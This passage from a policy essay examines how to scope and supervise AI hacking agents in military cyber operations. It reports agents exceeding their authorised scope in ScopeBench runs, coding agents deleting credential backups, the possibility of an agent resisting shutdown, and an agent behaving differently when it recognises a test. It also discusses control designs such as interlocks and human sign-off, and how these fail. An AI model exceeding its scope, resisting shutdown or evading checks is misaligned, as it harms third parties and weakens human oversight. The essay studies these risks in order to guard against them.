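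The ten-minute ceiling on effects looks like a rule in the same way a speed limit does. Both are precise and set in advance, two properties that Kaplow (2012) separates in *General Characteristics of Rules*. But a driver can check a speedometer, while the agent has to predict before it acts how long a service will be down, and a more precise number would not make that prediction easier.

Economists have a related explanation for why drafters leave gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals people give an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, but people almost never manage to write one. They can't think of everything, and working out and drafting more terms takes time and money. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to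 verify. People also leave some matters open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

All of these apply to the depot. The commander did not think of the oxygen, and the staff had no time to research every user of the server. Nobody outside Unit X can easily verify who manages the laptop. The commander may also prefer to decide about contractors' machines only when one turns up, which is reasonable if the agent will stop and ask.

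Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier research on AI safety. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. The worker knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the same idea in the law on people who act for others. Such a person has implied authority to do what they "reasonably understand" the task to require, and may have to pay for going beyond that authority.

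The vase example is less worrying for a language model, which has learned a lot about vases and hospitals from its training text. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Experienced lawyers got 59 percent right, and language models 88 percent. When the parties had chosen unusual terms, the models' score fell to about 60 percent, though they still did better than any group of people.

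Military mandates contain many unusual terms. For example, a commander may put one of Unit X's mail servers off limits because an ally is secretly reading it. No agent could infer this limit from the rest of the mandate, since the commander has good reason to leave out the explanation.

Training can also weaken the unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research showing that rewarding what is easy to measure can lead people to neglect what isn't, as when a teacher paid by test scores spends less time on creative work. Developers can easily measure whether an agent stopped the trucks, but will find it much harder to measure whether it left strangers alone. An agent that they reward mainly for stopping the trucks may therefore get worse at leaving strangers alone.

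### The arithmetic of repeated decisions

An agent may have to apply its mandate hundreds of times in one operation. Suppose it makes 300 independent decisions about scope and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Keeping that chance under 1 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 30,000, or about 1 in 300,000 if the agent made 3,000 decisions. These figures are illustrative, since no public source gives the error rate for a military agent.

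A single forbidden action matters because a later correct decision may not undo it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 hacking tasks that an agent could complete only by leaving its stated scope. It counted a run as a violation if the agent took even one forbidden action, and estimated that the models violated their scope in 13 to 66 percent of runs. Tasks with a permitted way to succeed should produce fewer violations. In 46 runs, an agent obtained the answer through a forbidden action and then did not submit it, but in a real network it would already have entered a machine outside its scope.

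The agent's errors would probably not be independent. Suppose that in one operation out of 100 it mistakes the hospital's part of the network for the depot's and gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong, and that it makes no errors in the other 99. Its average error rate is still 0.1 percent, but only about 1 percent of operations now contain errors, with about thirty in each. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the errors do. Thirty errors inside one hospital could easily be worse than single errors in many unimportant places.

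One error can also cause others. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) warns that a violation at one step can corrupt later ones, even when the later actions look harmless on their own. For example, if the agent wrongly records that the laptop belongs to Unit X, it may treat every client's password on it as an authorized target. The chance of a first error is still 26 percent, but the expected number of errors rises. If a commander runs fifty copies of the agent, all of them could also make the same mistake.

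### People improvise too

Human operators also work from vague orders. Canada's reviewers found ministerial authorizations that identified the target only as a "foreign actor." Western armies encourage improvisation through mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out much of the rest. In the doctrine described in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), subordinates have a duty to use their initiative. If a lieutenant can work from a statement of purpose, an AI agent that fills gaps in contracts better than lawyers do may not need more detail either.

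Hardly any mandate is complete, so this is a good reply to anyone who thinks an operator needs a complete one before acting. But the lieutenant's order works because the lieutenant supplies what it leaves out, and an agent may not supply the same things.

Mission command depends on trust and shared understanding, which commanders and subordinates build by training together. A model may know more than a lieutenant about hospital supply systems and still fail to use that knowledge. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to clean up a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, but three of the four agents also deleted a backup containing passwords or similar credentials. The models behind them could presumably have explained why someone might want to keep such a file. A lieutenant can make this kind of mistake too, but usually works slowly enough for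 a colleague to notice.

Fear of punishment helps keep the lieutenant obedient, but it doesn't restrain an agent. Developers could try to build in that fear, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that this could backfire, because an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers designing agents that treat the law itself as a reason to act, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people could. Such an agent would obey without sanctions, but it would still have to interpret its limits, such as whether "runs" includes the contractor's laptop.

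An agent's readiness to ask may matter more than fear. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of findings in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Other agents ask much less. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked a question in anywhere from 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs. The software around the model also affected the rate, with one OpenAI model asking in 31.8 percent of runs in one program and 10.5 percent in another.

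The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they did not consistently ask more when a mistake would do more damage. At the depot, such an agent might ask which of two servers to disable, but not whether to go ahead after it learned about the oxygen. A lieutenant would be more likely to ask about the oxygen. Having the agent ask about everything would not solve the problem because, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out, it would lose most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

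The agent's great advantage over a human officer is that its commander can test it thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts. If an agent completes 299 independent test operations without a scope error, the commander can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar operations would contain one. This holds even if errors within an operation are correlated, but not if the real network differs much from the test networks or if the agent recognizes a test and behaves differently.

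Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. When five experts reviewed 100 runs for Caldwell and colleagues, all five agreed on only 68 of them, and at least one expert dissented on about 12 percent of the individual actions. A commander could sensibly demand an error rate of 1 in 30,000 for a clear case, such as entering the hospital's patient records. But the experts might disagree about the laptop, and more test runs wouldn't settle the disagreement. The commander would have to decide what the right answer is and rewrite the mandate to say so.

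To help with the rewriting, a commander could run one agent against a copy of the depot's network under each of the four mandates and compare which machines it enters. Caldwell and colleagues found that stating each scope formally, with its own section on rules of engagement, did not consistently reduce violations compared with stating it casually. Thirty tasks are too few to show that wording never matters, but a drafter's time is probably better spent specifying whether the mandate covers the laptop than making the wording sound official.

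## Which limits can be checked by machine, and which need a person?

Engineers can enforce some limits in an AI agent's mandate even if the model misunderstands them. For example, they can put a check between the model and the software that runs its commands, and block any command sent to an address on a forbidden list. But a program can't decide whether disabling a server would harm too many civilians.

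### What software can check

Software can enforce a limit when it can read the relevant fact directly. It can cut the agent off at a deadline, withhold a password or take away a tool. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes one approach in which engineers write a formal policy on what the agent may do and verify it before the operation. The software then only has to compare each proposed action with the policy, which is quick. But the method needs precise limits, and a mission goal in ordinary language is usually too vague to verify.

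A check can also run correctly and still approve the wrong target, for example when an address on the list of permitted targets now belongs to a dentist. Limits on passwords are also hard to check by machine. Operators can withhold their own passwords, but an agent inside a network will find others, and a person has to decide which of those it may use.

Software can gather evidence about who owns a machine, where it is and which civilian services depend on it, but it often can't settle these questions. For example, public records show which company holds a network address, but that company may rent the machine to someone else. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant that would highlight which rules of engagement apply to what the sensors show and which actions those rules allow. It would use a catalog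 of objects such as military vehicles, hospitals and power plants. The predefined rules may not be enough when a situation changes quickly. A similar assistant for cyber operators could warn that a server seems to handle a clinic's appointments, but the lack of a warning would be only weak evidence that no civilian service depends on the server.

Judgments about proportionality, escalation and diplomatic damage are even harder to automate. A program can compare an estimate with a threshold once a person has set the threshold. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, uses a civilian casualty threshold taken from American practice. But planners often have no such estimate for an attack on a server, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how strongly an ally would object.

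| Part of the mandate | What software can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Block commands to machines that are not on the list | Whether the list is still right |
| Time | Cut the agent off at the deadline | What to do about unfinished work |
| Credentials | Withhold or cancel the operators' own passwords | Which passwords found on the way the agent may use |
| Tools | Remove tools or restrict their settings | Which tools the task needs |
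| Ownership | Show records and point out conflicts between them | Whether the machine counts as the target's |
| Location | Estimate the country | Whether the estimate is good enough, and whether to tell the host country |
| Civilian services | Warn of signs that a hospital or utility uses the machine | Whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead |
| Proportionality | Add up the harms that analysts have already estimated | Whether the harm is excessive |
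| Escalation | Warn that a system is on a list of sensitive ones | How the other government would react |
| Diplomatic cost | Identify the countries involved | Whether the operation is worth a dispute |

A commander can turn some of the uncertain items into firm rules by choosing a default. If the records don't show that the gang controls a machine, the software can hold the command until an officer answers. The software can't determine who owns the machine, but it can detect missing or inconsistent records.

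### Rules of engagement as code

Several proposals would let software apply such rules directly. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on a method for turning broad legal and ethical principles into rules with a trigger and a required response. In the ransomware case, the trigger might be "the next machine belongs to a hosting company" and the response "stop and notify the force commander."

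*Policy Cards* (2025) puts the rules in a file that other programs can read. Its example for a military planning assistant forbids any autonomous physical attack, sends the choice of targets to a person, requires checks for friendly forces and keeps a permanent record whenever someone overrides a rule. The example shows that the format can express rules of engagement, but getting an agent to follow them in an operation is much harder.

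Commanders also give their forces a purpose, which is harder to encode. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, mission orders suit autonomous systems, but a system would need the commander's intent in a form it can act on. An instruction like "Don't embarrass our allies" is harder to put in that form than an address, although most officers would understand it.

Another approach leaves the rules in ordinary language and has a language model apply them. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, tested this with simulated drones and ground vehicles at a military checkpoint. When someone gives an order, the software finds the three rules whose wording is most similar to it and passes them to a model, which proposes an action. A second copy of the model, with different instructions, then judges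 whether the action complies. In one example, a user orders every vehicle to the east gate, and the model declines because a rule requires at least one vehicle at each gate.

The best of the four small models succeeded in all the test scenarios and took 4.17 seconds to respond, which is encouraging for a checkpoint with four gates and a short rule book. In a network, the software could easily miss the relevant rule if it is worded differently from the agent's request. The judge may also repeat the planner's mistakes, since both use the same underlying model. At 4.17 seconds each, 3,000 decisions by a hacking agent would take about three and a half hours. Solanki and colleagues used an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, so better hardware would be faster.

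### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) set out the most detailed proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA is designed largely for companies whose agents deal with one another, but the paper also explains how armed forces could use it.

A defense ministry would first register each AI system. The entry names the ministry as the legally responsible party, and an attached mandate names the accountable officer and the authority that officer has delegated. Later checks compare the running system with a digital fingerprint stored in the entry, and an unauthorized update can end the system's authority. This would help with agents that change after their legal review. The public part of the register omits the responsible party's name, but an intelligence agency might still not want to list a secret hacking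 tool there.

Planners would then turn the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan into clauses. They would write the plan in the usual military format and pair its paragraphs with coded rules, each stating a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom to notify. Before the system acts, a program called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against the clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks. A machine learning component may make the result stricter, but it can't turn a denial into permission.

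For some classes of attack, planners can require approval from several officers. The commander and the legal officer would each have a separately administered interlock, which supplies part of a digital credential only if it allows the attack. The attack can't go ahead until enough parts arrive, so one faulty or compromised component can't authorize it alone. However, an interlock may be applying clauses that its officer approved earlier, so two approvals don't necessarily mean that two people looked at the case.

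Finally, a chip inside the device would enforce the most important clauses. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with Operation ACME VIGIL, in which a search and rescue drone flies through mountains and is likely to lose contact with its base. The drone's chip checks every maneuver against four clauses, even without a connection, while two more clauses run on the central system. If the commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the order takes effect only when the link returns. Until then, only the limits already in its plan can end the drone's authority, so they need to be fairly tight.

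The operation is fictional, and no one has published a test of AULA in a military or hacking operation. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations are under way at a supercomputing center, but they have not yet published the results or measured how much delay the interlock adds. The closest evidence they cite comes from a different system, which put a layer of fixed rules between government users and four leading models. It improved every model's scores across about 12,600 answers. Those models were giving advice to public servants, so the result is weak evidence about controlling an agent in a foreign network.

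Blycha and colleagues accept that nobody can fully translate a term like "reasonable" into code, so AULA keeps the legal term and attaches a narrower rule that software can enforce. In their example, a contract requires an agent to act "as a good agent," and the coded rule makes it call home five times a day for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy. The code controls what the agent may do at the time, but the ordinary words normally prevail in a later dispute.

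This is a sensible way to get a usable rule, but it moves the difficulty to the drafter. An agent can obey the coded rule and still break the order it represents. For example, the drafter of the depot mandate might pair "systems that Unit X runs" with a list of Unit X's security certificates, and the contractor's laptop might have one. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses do not constrain anything the drafter forgot. They suggest that a person or another model could also compare the act with the ordinary words, which would again require judgment.

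Governments' experience with coded law supports the same conclusion. New Zealand, Denmark and France have worked on rules that computers can apply, but most such projects are still pilots and concentrate on areas such as taxes and eligibility for benefits. A tax rule usually depends on facts that someone has already put on a form. The military limits most like this are probably deadlines and permitted addresses. Under AULA, the commander and the legal officer would still judge distinction and proportionality.

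AULA's chip would also fit a drone better than a hacking agent. A drone carries the chip, while a hacking agent's commands take effect on other people's computers. The operators could put the chip in their own machine and inspect commands as they leave. But Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* predicts that attackers will install small AI models on the computers they break into, where the models can make decisions without outside guidance. The chip could not check those decisions, so the operators would have to build the limits into the implanted software or forbid implants that make their own decisions.

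### When a person has to approve

If some decisions need a person, a government has to choose which ones. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, would approve some defensive measures by class. A company could suspend an agent or cut off its access without asking, because those steps are narrow, reversible and confined to systems the company controls. Entering an adversary's or a third country's systems would need government authorization. This boundary is clear, but almost every step of an offensive operation would need that authorization. A government would therefore need further classes, perhaps separating a server that only the targeted gang uses from one it shares with others.

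*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes varying autonomy with the phase of the mission. A system could have more freedom while it gathers and sorts information, but a person would have to approve each target and each engagement. In the ransomware case, the agent might explore alone, then wait for a person's approval before disabling the server. But while exploring, it might enter the hosting company's administration console, which could be the riskiest step. The phases would need to reflect the danger to third parties as well as how close the agent is to its final effect.

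The US Army is considering a different scale, on which human involvement depends on whether the country is at peace or at war. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that officials took up the idea after an exercise set during a 2027 Pacific crisis, with executives from 14 technology companies. They discussed the defense of military networks, where a slow response can mean losing the network. The argument for less human involvement during war is weaker for attacks abroad, because a mistake could draw another country into the war.

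For high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents, *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends executive-level approval with a written risk assessment, much as for covert action. It also recommends that states promise never to use such agents against nuclear command systems. A senior official can weigh the risks of a whole operation but can't follow the agent from machine to machine. Lower-level thresholds should therefore be events that software or an operator can detect. For example, "ask before entering a machine that the target doesn't control" is a more useful rule than "ask before doing anything dangerous."

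Approvals can also expire. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes expiry conditions for risks that tests can't rule out, with a named owner for each risk. A change in the agent's behavior could require a new approval even if nobody had updated its software. One way to detect such a change is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it some of the agent's tasks and compare the results. The drafter also has to decide what the agent may do after its approval expires. If it loses all authority halfway through changing a server, it may be unable to restore the server.

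Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a fuller set of safeguards in *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 Just Security article about the new White House program for private companies. Companies would have to try their agents on realistic test networks. Senior officials would certify that an agent was fit for the program, political leaders would decide whether its use was appropriate, and Congress would hear about refusals as well as approvals. During an operation, people would watch the agent live and could restrict it or shut it down. Bearman also wants tamper-proof logs, fewer permitted targets, stronger penalties for companies, and a report to Congress whenever an agent exceeds its scope.

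These safeguards seem proportionate, and certification, trials and logs would barely slow an operation once it had begun. But trials can't cover every machine an agent will encounter, so the program would still need an officer on duty. The logs would also need careful protection, because an adversary who obtained them could see exactly which machines the agent had entered.

The likely costs in speed differ a good deal:

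| Proposal | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|
| Approval by class | None inside an approved class, and a full review outside it |
| Sign-off at named thresholds | Minutes if the right officer is on duty, possibly days if a cabinet member must decide |
| Autonomy by mission phase | Little while the agent explores, then a wait before each effect |
| Expiry dates | None until the date, then a halt until someone renews the approval |
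| Trials on test networks | None during the operation, but weeks before a new model enters service |
| Records for later review | Very little |

Whether waiting for human approval matters depends on what the opponent is doing. According to figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited in Daily Sabah's *Whom will the militarization of AI serve?*, intruders took an average of 98 minutes to start moving through a network after breaking in during 2021, and 29 minutes in 2025. An hour's wait for a signature is too long for a team trying to stop such an intruder, though it is usually acceptable for a team that has watched a gang's server for a month.

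The delay from human approval depends on the number of decisions as much as the time each one takes. If an agent makes 300 decisions about scope and an officer spends two minutes on each, the approvals take ten hours. If software settles 290 of them and sends ten to the officer, the approvals take twenty minutes. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgment causes some delay, but argue that this gives a person time to assess proportionality and the risk to civilians. That is a good reason to wait if the person uses the time to make that assessment.

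### Whether sign-off becomes routine

An officer who has approved 200 sensible requests may approve the next one without reading it. This is hard to detect from approval rates because, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* explains, they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when its supervisors stop paying attention. Supervisors also have the least time to intervene when the system is busiest, which is when a mistake may do the most harm.

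Blycha and colleagues offer a partial reply. AULA would limit how often an agent could escalate decisions, and too many requests would narrow the agent's scope or bring in a second approver. It would also record each approval under the officer's name. They acknowledge that this record makes a careless approval traceable but doesn't prevent it. The record may make some officers more careful, but it may also lead others to refuse anything unusual to protect themselves.

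It would be better to ask officers for approval less often and test whether they review the requests carefully. Commands could count refusals and record the reasons, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends. They could also include a few fake requests that an attentive officer should refuse, such as an unexplained request to enter a hospital's network. If officers keep approving these, the human check isn't working, and the command should reduce the number of requests or give the agent less freedom.
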